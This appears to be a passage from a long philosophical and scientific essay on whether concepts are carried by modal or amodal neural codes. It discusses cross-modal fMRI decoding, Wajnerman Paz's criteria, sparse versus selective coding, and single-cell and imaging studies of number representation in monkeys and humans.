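Earlier studies identified different sets of areas. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) suspected this was because those studies used few, artificial categories, so they used much more varied material. For *Modality-Agnostic Representations are Widespread Across the Cortex*, they scanned six people who each saw more than 8,000 stimuli, either photographs of everyday scenes or short captions for such photographs.

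Their decoders take the brain activity for a stimulus and predict the list of numbers with which a pretrained deep learning model encodes that stimulus, rather than choosing between categories. The researchers then check whether the prediction is closer to the numbers for the right scene than to those for a wrong one, so guessing would succeed half of the time. The team's fuller account, *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026), reports that decoders trained on captions were right on average 73.3% of the time when participants saw photographs, and those trained on photographs were right 68.0% of the time with captions.

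To map the areas responsible, the researchers moved a patch about 9 millimetres in radius across the cortex and looked for areas that met four conditions. A decoder trained on both photographs and captions had to work for photographs and for captions, a decoder trained only on photographs had to work for captions, and a decoder trained only on captions had to work for photographs. The areas that met all four conditions were widespread, especially in the left hemisphere, with peaks near the border between the temporal and parietal lobes.

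A reviewer of *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* asked why the two transfer conditions weren't enough. In the table's separate arrangement, one neuron is purely visual and the other purely auditory, yet a decoder trained on both sights and sounds could get everything right by adding the two neurons' rates. Success with joint training is therefore compatible with two unimodal codes. The evidence of a shared pattern comes from the transfer conditions, and the first two conditions only make the test stricter.

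The map differs from Jung and colleagues' map, which showed similar patterns only in prefrontal cortex. This could be because captions and photographs are both seen, whereas Jung's participants also heard sounds. Nikolaus and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested whether their regions generalise to other senses.

### What transfer proves

When a decoder transfers from seen dogs to heard dogs, the two patterns share something that distinguishes them from the patterns for cars. This is good evidence of shared content, but what they share could be an amodal symbol, the silent word "dog", a feeling of fondness or a visual memory of a dog, among other things.

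Barsalou's worry about conjunction analysis, that both cues may call up the same visual memory, therefore applies here too. It is a serious worry for the transfer between photographs and captions. Participants had to press a button whenever a stimulus matched the one before it, and sometimes one was a caption and the other a photograph. Someone who has just read "a man riding a wave" and must recognise a matching picture has good reason to imagine the scene. The researchers acknowledge that the task could have encouraged participants to picture the captions or silently describe the photographs.

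They also had each participant imagine three scenes in the scanner. Decoders trained on both photographs and captions identified the imagined scene 84.5% of the time against the other two and 72.5% against a set of 73 candidates. The areas where patterns transferred between photographs and captions tended to be those where imagined scenes could be decoded, and the two maps had a correlation of 0.41 in the left hemisphere and 0.62 in the right.

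Nikolaus and colleagues take this as support for truly modality-invariant patterns, since the patterns extend to imagery. Barsalou could use the same numbers to argue that the shared pattern *is* imagery. A simple version of his reading is less likely, though, because the map for imagined scenes resembled the map for decoding photographs from photographs less closely, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.40. If participants were fully re-creating what they had seen, we might expect the resemblance to be greatest for imagined scenes. A schematic image would still fit, because it could involve the later visual areas without the detail that helps a decoder with real photographs.

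*Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* cites a 2024 study of timing by Dirani and Pylkkänen, who recorded the brain's magnetic fields. They concluded that modality-independent representations contain both semantic and visual features. If so, a pattern shared across the senses can contain visual information without being purely visual.

One stricter test of the visual explanation is to look for transfer between hearing and touch in people blind from birth, who have no visual memories to call up. Transfer in the same regions as in sighted people would show that those regions can share content across the senses without mental pictures, though sighted people might still use pictures there.

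A second control is to include some objects that look alike but are unrelated in meaning, such as a ball and an orange, and others that are related but look different, such as a ball and a tennis racket. Suppose a decoder trained on pictures misidentifies the sound of a bouncing ball. If it usually chooses the orange, the shared pattern is probably visual, and if it usually chooses the racket, the pattern probably reflects association or meaning. The experimenter would need to measure beforehand how similar people find the objects' shapes, and include enough objects to show whether the errors are consistent.

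Imagery may also be recognisable from activity in the part of early visual cortex that serves the centre of gaze. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, decoders could not identify heard sounds from this area, but according to *Contextual modulation of primary visual cortex by auditory signals*, they could identify imagined ones. If imagery explains a transfer between sights and sounds, the sounds should produce a decodable signal there, and the transfer should be stronger in people or trials where the signal is stronger. The absence of this signal would count against deliberate imagery, but hardly against a faint, automatic visual memory.

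Transfer between touch and sight is less likely to depend on a shared mental picture. The University of Toronto's *Massage stones help scientists uncover role of prefrontal cortex in sensory perception* describes an experiment in which people judged whether pictured scenes were warm or cold, and later held stones at 45 or 9 degrees Celsius. Activity patterns in prefrontal cortex distinguished warm from cold in both cases, and a decoder trained on the stones could predict whether a pictured scene was warm. A hot stone and a cold one look the same, so a visual memory is an unlikely link. But a modal theorist can say that seeing a sunny beach partly re-enacts the feeling of warmth. The shared element could also be the word "warm", since the participants had judged the pictures as warm or cold.

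This reply can be made for any pair of senses, because re-enactment can run in either direction. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to show that the shared pattern isn't in the format of sight, touch or any other sense. Transfer alone can't show this, because it would be perfect with either a compressed multimodal code or an arbitrary symbol. In the example of the imaginary cells for a mouse, a terrier and a lion, the orderly cell's rate rises by 35 from mouse to lion and the arbitrary cell's rate falls by 15, and each change is the same for sight and hearing.

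Decoding which sense was used from a population's activity doesn't show whether the format is modal or amodal either. The second neuron in the parallel arrangement could reflect an auditory format, or it could encode an entry such as "source = hearing" in an amodal description. People often remember whether they saw something or only heard about it, so an amodal system would need some way to record this.

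The parallelism score could help more if experimenters also applied it to steps between contents. The orderly cell's rate changes by +15 from mouse to terrier and by +20 from terrier to lion, so both steps towards a larger animal have the same direction. The arbitrary cell's rate changes by +20 and then by −35. A population is organised by something like size if the same kind of change in content shifts its activity in parallel directions, and otherwise its code may be a list of labels. This test would separate orderly codes from arbitrary ones, although an orderly code could still be amodal. It can't be done with only two categories, such as animals and tools, because there is only one step between them.

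## Judging a code by the demand it serves

The criteria so far examine what neurons respond to. In 2018, a year before publishing the stability criterion, Wajnerman Paz proposed asking instead why the brain uses the code it does. A file format for photographs can save space because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Someone who found a list of phone numbers stored in that format could still infer that the format was made for pictures.

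On this proposal, a code is modal if and only if it meets a special demand of a perceptual task. It is amodal if it meets only general demands, such as saving energy, or the special demands of a non-sensory task, such as remembering a list. The demand must be specific to perception but need not be specific to one sense. Prinz thought that the best representations for light would not suit sound, whereas Wajnerman Paz allows several senses to share a code. If touch and hearing represent frequency by the same intervals between spikes, that code could still be modal.

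Barsalou had already suggested that sensory pathways probably evolved for particular computations. Wajnerman Paz adds a way to test this, taken from the efficient coding tradition in neuroscience. Researchers first specify what a task requires, such as transmitting an image with few spikes. They then model several codes the brain could plausibly use and calculate how well each meets the requirement. If the best code matches the neural recordings, the requirement is a candidate explanation of why the brain uses that code.

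### Inherited codes

Patients can lose concepts without losing perception, so Wajnerman Paz thinks the modal view is plausible only if concepts are separate from the representations in sensory systems. But a brain area that does no perceiving has no perceptual demands to meet. Wajnerman Paz answers that such an area could have copied its code from perceptual systems, which would have developed it first, in evolution or in childhood. Prinz's idea that concepts are copies of perceptual representations can be read this way.

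Brains do reuse components. In divisive normalisation, for example, the response of each neuron in a group is divided by the group's activity. Many brain areas use this operation for different purposes, such as increasing sensitivity or making stimuli easier to tell apart. This makes copying plausible, but such a widespread operation may also serve a demand that these areas share, which would make it amodal.

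Classifying codes by inheritance makes a code's format depend partly on its history. Two areas could have identical patterns of activity even though one copied its code from vision and the other developed its code to store memories. The first code would be modal and the second amodal, and recordings from adult brains might not show which was which.

### Dense, sparse, distributed and selective codes

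The density of a code is the fraction of a population's cells that are active together to represent a content. It ranges from almost 0 to about 1/2, because above 1/2 the brain could swap active and inactive cells and keep the same information with less activity. A dense code has a density near 1/2, and a sparse code uses only a few active cells for each content.

Codes also differ in whether contents share cells. In a distributed code, contents share cells, so an observer has to look at several cells to identify a content. In a selective code, each cell responds to only one content. Here are two ways four cells, A to D, can represent four contents.

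| Content | Active cell in a selective code | Active cells in a distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | A | A and B |
| Cat | B | A and C |
| Car | C | B and D |
| Van | D | C and D |

Activity in cell A means "dog" in the selective code but "dog or cat" in the distributed code, where only the activity of cell B or C shows which of the two it is.

Sparse codes need not be selective. If two cells out of a thousand represent each content and different pairs share cells, the code is sparse and distributed. If 400 of the thousand cells respond only to dogs, the code for dogs is selective but not sparse. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (2008) describes a sparse code in rats whose cells were broadly tuned to frequency. Few cells responded vigorously to any one tone, and half didn't respond to any of the sounds.

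### Capacity and energy

If a population has *n* cells, and *p* of them are active for each content, the number of contents it can represent is

n! ÷ [(n − p)! p!]

where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. With one active cell per content, 100 contents need 100 cells. With two, 15 cells are enough, because 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105, whereas 14 cells would allow only 91 combinations. With three, 10 cells are enough, because 10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 120.

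A code with fewer cells usually uses less energy, but active cells use more than silent ones. Suppose a silent cell uses 1 unit and an active cell uses *c* more. The three codes then use 100 + *c*, 15 + 2*c* and 10 + 3*c* units. If *c* is 3, the totals are 103, 21 and 19, so the code with three active cells uses the least. If *c* is 10, they are 110, 35 and 40, so the code with two active cells uses the least. The selective code uses the least only if *c* is more than 85.

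Wajnerman Paz takes a fuller version of this argument from David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, who estimated how much energy signalling uses in the brain's grey matter. Any task benefits from saving energy, so a distributed code that the brain uses for this reason would be amodal. They also showed that the high energy use of spikes favours codes with few active cells. Saving energy may therefore also explain sparseness, the modal theorist's best example of a code that serves perception.

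### Sparse codes and natural images

Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that visual neurons adapted to regularities in the images that reach the eye. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually belong to the same surface, and surfaces meet at edges. A cell that responds to an edge can therefore represent a row of points.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested this kind of idea in a 1996 model, which learned a set of features that could be added together to rebuild patches of natural photographs. Training reduced a cost of the form

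cost = error in the rebuilt image + λ × total activity

where λ sets how heavily activity counts. The model did best when it could rebuild each patch accurately from a few features. The features it learned were small, tilted strips of a particular width, much like the receptive fields of many cells in primary visual cortex (V1).

Froudarakis, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates read-out of natural scenes*, tested the prediction in mice. They made films with a camera on a mouse's head and then scrambled them. The scrambled films kept simpler statistics, such as how strongly nearby points resemble each other, but lost the structure that produces edges. The researchers recorded up to 510 neighbouring V1 cells at a time. On their scale, average sparseness was 0.26 for the natural films and 0.21 for the scrambled ones, and the code was sparser for the natural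 films at 293 of 315 recording sites. A decoder also told scenes in the natural films apart more easily than scenes in the scrambled ones.

The average firing rate hardly differed between the two kinds of film, so a lower spike count doesn't explain the difference in sparseness. This is good evidence that the code is suited to the structure of natural scenes. The effect also appeared in awake mice that were running or moving their whiskers, but not in mice sitting still, so it depends on the animal's state as well as the images.

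Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, found much greater sparseness in two awake monkeys. They showed each monkey 2,250 natural images and imaged about a thousand cells. On average, only about 0.5% of the cells responded to a given image at more than half of their own maximum. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, a decoder picked the right image out of 2,250 in 28% of cases for one monkey and 21% for the other. With all the responses, its accuracy was 54% and 38%, so the few strong responses carried much of the information, but not all.

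Sparse firing can be misleading, however. Suppose four cells fire 9, 1, 1 and 1 times per second for every image. The code looks sparse because one cell fires most of the spikes, but it carries no information about which image is present. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this pseudosparseness and measure it as the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli. This correlation should be 0 for a truly sparse code, but in recordings from several areas of monkey cortex it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Lehky and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of sparse coding should be re-examined.

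This criticism affects Tang and colleagues' result less than it may seem to. Each of their cells responded strongly to only about 0.5% of the images, and most responded strongly to at least one, so the active cells must have changed from image to image. The correlations that Lehky and colleagues measured also depend heavily on differences in how much cells fire spontaneously, whereas Tang and colleagues measured changes from each cell's baseline. However, *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* mentions recent studies that found V1 responses in mice and monkeys to be neither sparse nor reducible to a few dimensions.

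Even if V1 is sparse, whether its code counts as modal depends on how we describe the demand it serves. The code is modal if the demand is to represent natural images with few active cells, which is peculiar to vision, but amodal if the demand is to represent an area's usual input with few active cells, which applies to every brain area. Tang and colleagues cite an argument, based on the energy that spikes use, that fewer than 1% of the neurons in any area should be substantially active at once. Efficient coding models don't settle which description to choose. Perhaps the general demand explains why V1 is sparse and the visual one explains which features its cells prefer. In that case the modal part of the code is its features, and sparseness in another brain area would be little evidence of whether that area had inherited a visual code.

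### Selective codes and the blending problem

Selective codes need many cells, so something besides economy must explain them. One possible explanation is the need to keep several things in mind at once. In the four-cell example, thinking of a dog and a van together activates all four cells of the distributed code. Thinking of a cat and a car does the same, so nobody could tell from the activity which pair the person had in mind. This is the blending problem, also known as the superposition catastrophe. The selective code avoids it because the dog and the van activate A and D, while the cat and the car activate B and C.

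Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent neural network to hold several words at once and repeat them. The units in such a network feed back into one another and can keep information active. The network developed units that responded to particular letters and words. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the need to hold several items at once may also be why some cortical neurons are so selective. If they are right, selective codes in memory areas serve a non-sensory demand and are amodal.

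But the networks needed few selective units for three-word lists, and more only as the lists got longer. Wajnerman Paz takes this to show that distributed codes can avoid blending up to a limit. An amodal theorist would have to show that the brain's memory tasks exceed that limit. It is also doubtful that the brain learns the way these networks were trained, so it may not arrive at the same solution.

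Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-term memory for serial order*, had built a recurrent network that recalled lists using distributed codes for each item together with its position. Suppose one set of cells A to D stores the first item and another such set stores the second. "Dog, van" activates A and B in the first set and C and D in the second. "Cat, car" activates A and C in the first and B and D in the second. The two lists now activate different cells, but the code needs eight cells instead of four. The network also stores the order of the items, which the single set of selective cells does not.

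Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models*, objected that the model codes the same letter differently in different positions, whereas most recent theories of short-term memory store items separately from their order. In the example, what the network learned about "dog" in first position would not automatically apply to "dog" in second position. The brain may use both kinds of code. According to Botvinick and Plaut's *Postscript*, Bowers's group points out that studies reporting neurons for combinations of item and position often also reported neurons for an item in any position.

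It is also unclear whether avoiding blending is a non-sensory demand. Someone looking at a street has to represent a dog and a van at the same time, just as someone remembering the street does. If perception needs selective codes for this reason too, the demand is not specific to memory. Wajnerman Paz could still call the code amodal if the demand is general, but a demand shared only by perception and memory fits neither half of the definition.

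### Reading single prefrontal cells

Wajnerman Paz argues that prefrontal cortex, at least, uses a selective code. Researchers can often read a task variable, such as a picture's category, from a single prefrontal cell, and Wajnerman Paz holds that this is possible only if the code is selective.

Being able to read a variable from a cell shows only that the cell carries information about that variable. A selective code also requires that the cell respond to nothing else. In the distributed code of the four-cell example, cell A is active for dogs and cats and silent for cars and vans. An experimenter who recorded only cell A could tell animals from vehicles every time, although the cell can't tell dogs from cats and every content shares its cells with others.

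The recordings suggest that prefrontal cells often do not meet this requirement. In Cromer's experiment, 104 cells distinguished both cats from dogs and sports cars from sedans. Cells with mixed selectivity do not meet the requirement by definition, and Rigotti's decoding results suggest that some of the information was available only from the cells as a group. Wajnerman Paz cites this work in support of a selective code, but it fits a distributed code better.

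The argument is stronger for the hippocampus. Some hippocampal cells in rats fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place, and others fire at a particular moment in a sequence of events. Human concept cells respond to very few of the people and things that experimenters show, but they are not perfectly selective. One cell that responded to Oprah Winfrey also responded to Whoopi Goldberg.

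Losing the prefrontal evidence doesn't necessarily weaken the amodal view, because Wajnerman Paz also argues, based on energy, that distributed codes are amodal. But if a theorist can use either kind of code as evidence for amodality, the test is weak. A prefrontal code that only a perceptual demand could explain would count against the view.

### Sparseness in the hippocampus and frontal lobe

Modal theorists can predict that if areas for higher cognition inherited their code from the senses, those areas should also use a sparse code. In 2018, Wajnerman Paz knew of no measurements that tested this. Researchers have since produced relevant evidence from the human hippocampus.

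In *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025) analysed recordings from epilepsy patients who saw a series of pictures and later had to say which pictures in a second series they had seen before. If each memory involves only a few cells, most cells should respond alike to old and new pictures, but old pictures should produce a few more exceptionally strong responses. The researchers therefore measured skewness, which is higher when a distribution has a longer tail of large values.

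Across 736 hippocampal cells, skewness was 4.17 for old pictures and 3.05 for new ones. This difference was not quite significant, but it was significantly larger than the difference in the amygdala, where skewness was slightly lower for old pictures. Hippocampal skewness was 4.82 for old pictures that patients correctly remembered, significantly higher than for new ones. Removing the strongest 0.25% of responses made the visible difference between old and new pictures disappear. The result replicates a finding that Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues reported in *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (2022).

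These measurements are indirect. Electrodes sample few of a patient's hippocampal cells, so the data show that strong responses to old pictures were rare, but not what fraction of the hippocampus was active at once. Tallman and colleagues also can't rule out that different memories share some cells. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* reports cells that respond to the combination of elements in an episode rather than to any single element, which could lead to such overlap.

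There is less evidence for prefrontal cortex. The nearest area that Lehky and colleagues examined is the frontal eye field, a part of the frontal lobe that helps control eye movements. Its pseudosparseness was 0.97 for shapes and 0.94 for locations, so mostly the same cells were active whatever the monkey saw. But the researchers used only eight shapes and eight locations, and in their own model a narrow range of stimuli raises the index. Nor can we infer density from Duncan and Miller's estimate that about 30% of prefrontal cells carry any given task variable. A cell can carry a variable by firing 10 times per second for one value and 12 for another, so the estimate doesn't tell us how many cells are strongly active at a given moment.

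Suppose the hippocampus uses a sparse code, as the modal theorist predicts. Tallman and colleagues explain the sparseness differently, on the grounds that if memories shared most of their cells, storing new ones would disrupt old ones. Avoiding that disruption is a demand of memory, so by Wajnerman Paz's definition the sparse code would be amodal. The modal theorist needs to show that the hippocampus copied its sparseness from the senses. One approach would be to raise animals with abnormal visual experience and check whether sparseness changes in the hippocampus as well as in V1. Even a change in both would be ambiguous, since altered input from V1 could affect the hippocampus without any copying.

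A memory code could also be sparse because of the demands of perception and selective because of the demands of memory, which would give it both a modal and an amodal aspect. Wajnerman Paz compares this possibility to hybrid theories of concepts. If sparseness and selectivity instead occurred in separate cell populations, the result would resemble the pluralist view that people have several kinds of concept.

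### Two criteria, two verdicts

The demand criterion and the stability criterion come from the same author, but they classify cells differently.

| Cells | Stability criterion | Demand criterion |
|---|---|---|
| V1 cells with sparse responses to natural images | Unimodal | Modal, if the structure of images explains the sparseness |
| Superior colliculus cells that combine sight and sound | Multimodal | Probably modal, because locating things by sight and sound is a perceptual task |
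| Concept cells with stable responses to several senses | Multimodal | Amodal, if their selectivity serves memory |
| Prefrontal cells that lose their responses when the task changes | Amodal | Undecided until researchers know the code and what it is for |

The last row is the most awkward. In 2018, Wajnerman Paz held that adaptive coding and mixed selectivity concern the information that cells carry, and don't by themselves show which code the cells use. A cell that switches from carrying information about colours to carrying information about tones might represent both in the same code. Yet *Using neural response properties to draw the distinction between modal and amodal* classifies prefrontal cells as amodal because of their adaptive coding.

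The two claims are consistent if "amodal" means different things in them. In the later proposal, a cell is amodal if it has no lasting relation to any sense. In the earlier one, whether a cell is amodal depends on the kind of code it uses. A prefrontal cell could then be amodal by the later definition and still use a sparse code that its area inherited from vision. But on this reading, the stability criterion doesn't address format, which Wajnerman Paz had called the only substantial difference between the two camps.

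Alternatively, adaptability could be a non-sensory demand. Prefrontal cortex has to handle whatever task comes next, and cells may be easier to reassign under some codes than others. Adaptive coding would then be evidence for an amodal code under both criteria. To argue this, Wajnerman Paz would have to give up the claim that adaptive coding concerns only information, and show that the demand occurs either only in non-sensory tasks or in all of them. The second may be easier to show, since the task affected visual cells about as often as prefrontal ones in McKee's recordings.

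The demand criterion classifies concept cells more plausibly than the stability criterion does. A cell that responds to one person in pictures, in writing and in speech is a good candidate for part of a concept, and its code may well exist to keep memories apart. But applying the demand criterion requires explaining why the cells are selective, whereas the stability criterion requires only recordings of how they respond.

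## Number as a test case

Wajnerman Paz's two criteria give different results for several kinds of cell, but the recordings used to reach those results come from different tasks and different contents. We can make a fairer comparison by applying every criterion to number, because researchers have recorded cells that respond to number in several areas of monkey cortex, mapped such responses in the human brain, and studied how people judge number by sight, hearing and touch.

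Number is also the favourite example of amodal content. Nieder points out that three flashes of light and three calls are both instances of three. Flashes and calls share no sensory quality, and even within vision, three dots can appear side by side or one after another. But abstract content can still be represented in a visual format, for example by a schematic image of three blobs.

### Judging number by sight and hearing

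People and many other animals can judge roughly how many items they see or hear without counting, an ability psychologists attribute to an approximate number system. Its judgments follow Weber's law, so the smallest difference someone can reliably notice grows in proportion to the numbers. Telling 16 from 20 is about as hard as telling 8 from 10, because the ratio is the same. According to *An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate on the format* (Raia, 2023), the law holds for sounds in a sequence as well as for objects in a scene. People who add sounds to objects are also not significantly slower than people who add only sounds or only objects. Machery takes both findings as evidence that the number system is amodal.

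The shared law is weak evidence for a common code, because judgments of loudness and brightness also roughly follow it, and nobody infers that those two share a code. Stronger evidence is that people can add numbers across the senses with no loss in performance. People judging the properties of objects slowed down when they switched from taste to hearing, so we might expect a similar delay if the brain kept seen and heard numbers in separate formats. However, Tokita and Ishiguchi found that people compare numbers more precisely when all the items appear at once than when they appear one by one, which suggests more than one mechanism.

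In *A generalized sense of number*, Arrighi, Togoli and Burr (2014) used adaptation to look for a shared mechanism. Participants watched flashes for 40 seconds and then estimated the number of flashes in a new sequence. Their estimates fell by about 16% after a stream of eight flashes per second and rose by about 24% after two per second. For a sequence of ten flashes, the estimates after the two kinds of adaptation therefore differed by about four.

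The effect carried over between the senses. Adapting to tones changed estimates of flashes as much as estimates of tones, with a gap of about 3.4 for ten items. Adapting to flashes produced a gap of 2.8 for tones and 4.0 for flashes. The effect also depended on position, and the gap almost disappeared when participants adapted to flashes on the left and judged flashes on the right. A habit of giving low answers would have affected both sides, so the effect looks perceptual.

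These results fit Arrighi and colleagues' interpretation that several senses feed one number system. But participants may have adapted to the rate of the items instead, since every test sequence lasted two seconds and more items meant a faster rate. Rate can't fully explain the results, because adapting to flashes also changed estimates of dots that appeared all at once. However, adapting to dots affected estimates of flashes much less, and only eight people took part in the study. Adaptation also can't show whether the senses share one representation or have separate ones that influence each other.

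### Cells tuned to seen and heard number

Single-cell recordings can address that question. Nieder (2012), in *Supramodal numerosity selectivity of neurons in primate prefrontal and posterior parietal cortices*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that had to remember a number from one to four. The number came either as dots that appeared one by one or as bursts of noise. After a delay of 1.2 seconds, the monkey saw an array of dots and released a lever if it contained the same number. One monkey was correct on 88% of trials and the other on 92%, and they did about equally well with dots and sounds. Nieder varied the length and rhythm of the sequences so the monkeys couldn't rely on duration instead of number.

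The recordings came from lateral prefrontal cortex and from the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), which lies deep in a groove of the parietal lobe. A cell counted as tuned if its firing rate varied significantly with number. Most of these cells had a preferred number and fired progressively less for numbers further from it.

| | Prefrontal cortex | VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Cells recorded | 232 | 200 |
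| Tuned to the number of dots during the sequence | 67 | 22 |
| Tuned to the number of sounds during the sequence | 42 | 20 |
| Tuned to both | 25 | 6 |
| Expected to be tuned to both if unrelated | 12 | 2 |
| Tuned to number during the delay, across both senses | 30 (13%) | 20 (10%) |
| Of these, cells whose overall rate also depended on the sense | 18 | 7 |

In both areas, more cells responded to number in both senses than expected by chance, but most of the cells tuned during the sequence responded to number in only one sense. Neither a set of separate sensory codes nor a single supramodal code describes such a population.

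A cell tuned to number in both senses might still prefer different numbers in each, such as two dots and four sounds. In prefrontal cortex, the preferred numbers for dots and sounds were moderately correlated (0.49), and for each number from one to four, some cells preferred that number in both senses. In VIP, only cells that preferred one had matching preferences. These cells fire most for the first item, so they might be responding to the start of a sequence rather than to number. VIP therefore offers little evidence of a shared code while the items are being presented.

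The results for the delay are different. Of the 30 prefrontal cells, 12 showed no significant effect of whether the number was seen or heard, about 5% of all the cells recorded there. In VIP, the figure was 13 cells, or 6.5%. If only these cells count as supramodal, they are no more common in prefrontal cortex than in VIP. The method may also overcount supramodal cells in both areas. Nieder tested the effect of number across dot and sound trials together, so a cell with strong tuning for dots and very little for sounds could in principle have passed the test.

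A cell can encode number in a way that generalises across the senses even if its firing rate depends on the sense. One prefrontal cell fired most for four items in both senses but fired more overall in one of them. Its two tuning curves had much the same shape at different heights, as in the parallel arrangement of seen and heard dogs and cars. The cells also seem to matter for behaviour. When monkeys made mistakes, activity for the preferred number during the delay fell by 26% in prefrontal cortex and 16% in VIP.

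Nieder concludes that some cells form a supramodal representation of number, and argues that learning can't simply explain these cells because the monkeys never had to match a sequence of sounds to a sequence of dots. But a modal explanation is still possible because of how the monkeys were trained. They first spent months on sequences of dots. Then a sound accompanied each dot on half of the trials, and over several weeks the dots faded until only the sounds were left. Neurons responding to the third dot and the third sound were therefore active together many times, which is how a cell assembly forms. A sound might later have reactivated part of the response to the missing dot.

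The task allows a similar explanation. The monkeys always had to match the number to an array of dots, so a cell's activity after three sounds might have reflected an expectation of seeing three dots. To test this, experimenters could have monkeys match dots to sounds as well as sounds to dots. If the delay activity still followed number in the same way, visual expectation would be a much less likely explanation.

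*Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* (2013) reports that in monkeys that had never learned a number task, the same two brain areas contain cells tuned to the number of items. So training didn't create the tuning for seen number. The untrained monkeys only saw items, though, so training may still have created the match between seen and heard number.

The parietal cells may also have functions other than representing number. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes an experiment in which inactivating VIP or a neighbouring area made monkeys worse at distinguishing colours as well as numbers. Another experiment did find effects on the number of movements that monkeys made, so the evidence is mixed. The area may contribute to attention or decisions in general, which would help explain why its cells respond to input from several senses.

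### Matching numbers and comparing frequencies

The best comparison for Nieder's experiment is one by Vergara and colleagues (2016), in which monkeys compared the frequencies of vibrations and sounds. About a quarter of the task-selective cells in the pre-supplementary motor area used a similar code for both. Frequency is a sensory property, but in this task it was closely related to number. Each stimulus lasted half a second, so a frequency of 10 per second meant five pulses, and a monkey could have found the higher frequency by judging which stimulus had more pulses.

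*Neuronas individuales de la corteza motora pre-suplementaria (pre-SMA) codifican información* (Vergara de la Fuente, 2019) describes the experiment in more detail. The monkeys compared two frequencies, each presented by touch or sound, in all four combinations. They had to remember the first frequency for three seconds, then press one of two buttons to report whether the second was higher or lower. The cells carried less information about the remembered frequency when the monkeys answered wrongly. Because some cells encode information from more than one sense, Vergara de la Fuente suggests that the brain uses amodal circuits. The experiment rules out completely separate circuits for touch and hearing, but the cells could equally be multimodal.

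*Supramodal parametric working memory processing in humans* reports similar evidence from people. Electrical activity in right prefrontal cortex varied with a remembered frequency in much the same way in each of three modality conditions, while activity in early sensory areas depended on which sense had received the stimulus.

The cells in the two monkey experiments used different codes, however. A number cell tuned to three might fire 8, 16, 30 and 18 times per second for one, two, three and four items. Most frequency cells instead fired steadily faster, or steadily slower, as the frequency rose, for example 8, 14, 20 and 26 times per second for four increasing frequencies. Nieder thinks the tasks explain the difference. Peaked tuning is useful for deciding whether an array contains exactly three dots, whereas a steadily changing rate is useful for deciding which of two stimuli has more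 of something.

The task explains the difference between the two codes better than several alternatives do. Both groups of monkeys had trained intensively, so the amount of training can't account for the difference. The brain area can't either, because earlier experiments found both codes in the lower part of lateral prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal cells also show peaked tuning to the fineness of visual stripes when monkeys have to match them. Since stripe fineness is also sensory, this is evidence against the idea that the codes differ because number is abstract and frequency is sensory. Network simulations also support the task explanation.

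*Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports that cells in this parietal area changed their firing rate in a graded way as the number of items in their receptive fields went from 2 to 32, so number can have a steadily changing code too. Roitman and colleagues suggest that such cells might supply the input to cells tuned to particular numbers. If so, the two codes could be successive stages of one process, and which one an experimenter finds might depend on where the electrode is.

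If Nieder's explanation is right, monkeys that have to say which of two displays has more dots should have number cells whose firing rates change steadily with number, and monkeys that have to match vibrations should have frequency cells with peaked tuning. In monkeys that switch between the two kinds of task, the same cell might change its code. As of Nieder's 2017 review, nobody had tested this with identical stimuli.

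If the prediction is right, the brain has no single code for number, and a cell's code depends more on the animal's task than on the sense through which it perceives the items. That is easier to reconcile with an amodal account than with one on which the code comes from vision. A modal theorist can reply that animals match and compare things they see all the time, so matching and comparing could be perceptual tasks.

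Peaked tuning may also make it easier to connect numbers with symbols. In monkeys that had learned to associate shapes with numbers, some prefrontal cells responded equally well to three dots and to the shape that stood for three. Nieder argues that a cell already tuned to three only has to connect with the new shape. Linking shapes to a code that rises steadily with number would be harder, because the shapes have no order.

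### Separate maps in the human brain

Brain imaging in people gives a different result. Jeong, Soch and colleagues (2026), in *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps*, scanned twelve people with a 7 Tesla scanner, which produces finer images than the usual 3 Tesla scanner. The participants saw arrays of one to five dots and heard sequences of one to five beeps. Their only task was to press a button when the dots changed colour or the beeps became much higher in pitch, so they didn't have to judge number.

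The researchers modelled the response of each small patch of cortex to a number *x* as

response = exp[−½ × ((ln *x* − ln *μ*) ÷ *σ*)²]

where *μ* is the patch's preferred number and *σ* sets how broad its tuning is. Because the formula uses logarithms, ratios matter more than differences. If *μ* is 2 and *σ* is 0.5, the response is 1 for two items, 0.72 for three, and 0.38 for both one and four, since one is half of two and four is double. This is the form of tuning we would expect from Weber's law.

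The model fitted responses to both dots and beeps. For both, neighbouring patches of cortex tended to prefer similar numbers, so the preferences formed maps. Less cortex preferred larger numbers, and its tuning was broader. But the maps were in different places, and no region showed tuning to both seen and heard number. Each hemisphere had six maps for seen number, in occipital, temporal, parietal and frontal areas, and two for heard number, in superior temporal and premotor cortex.

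Jeong and colleagues describe this as a common coding scheme in anatomically separate populations. A shared form of code therefore doesn't require a shared representation. If the format of a representation is only the shape of its tuning, seen and heard number have the same format in these maps, even though no cell or region has to represent both. If format also includes the connections that give activity its meaning, the two maps could have different formats despite their similar tuning curves.

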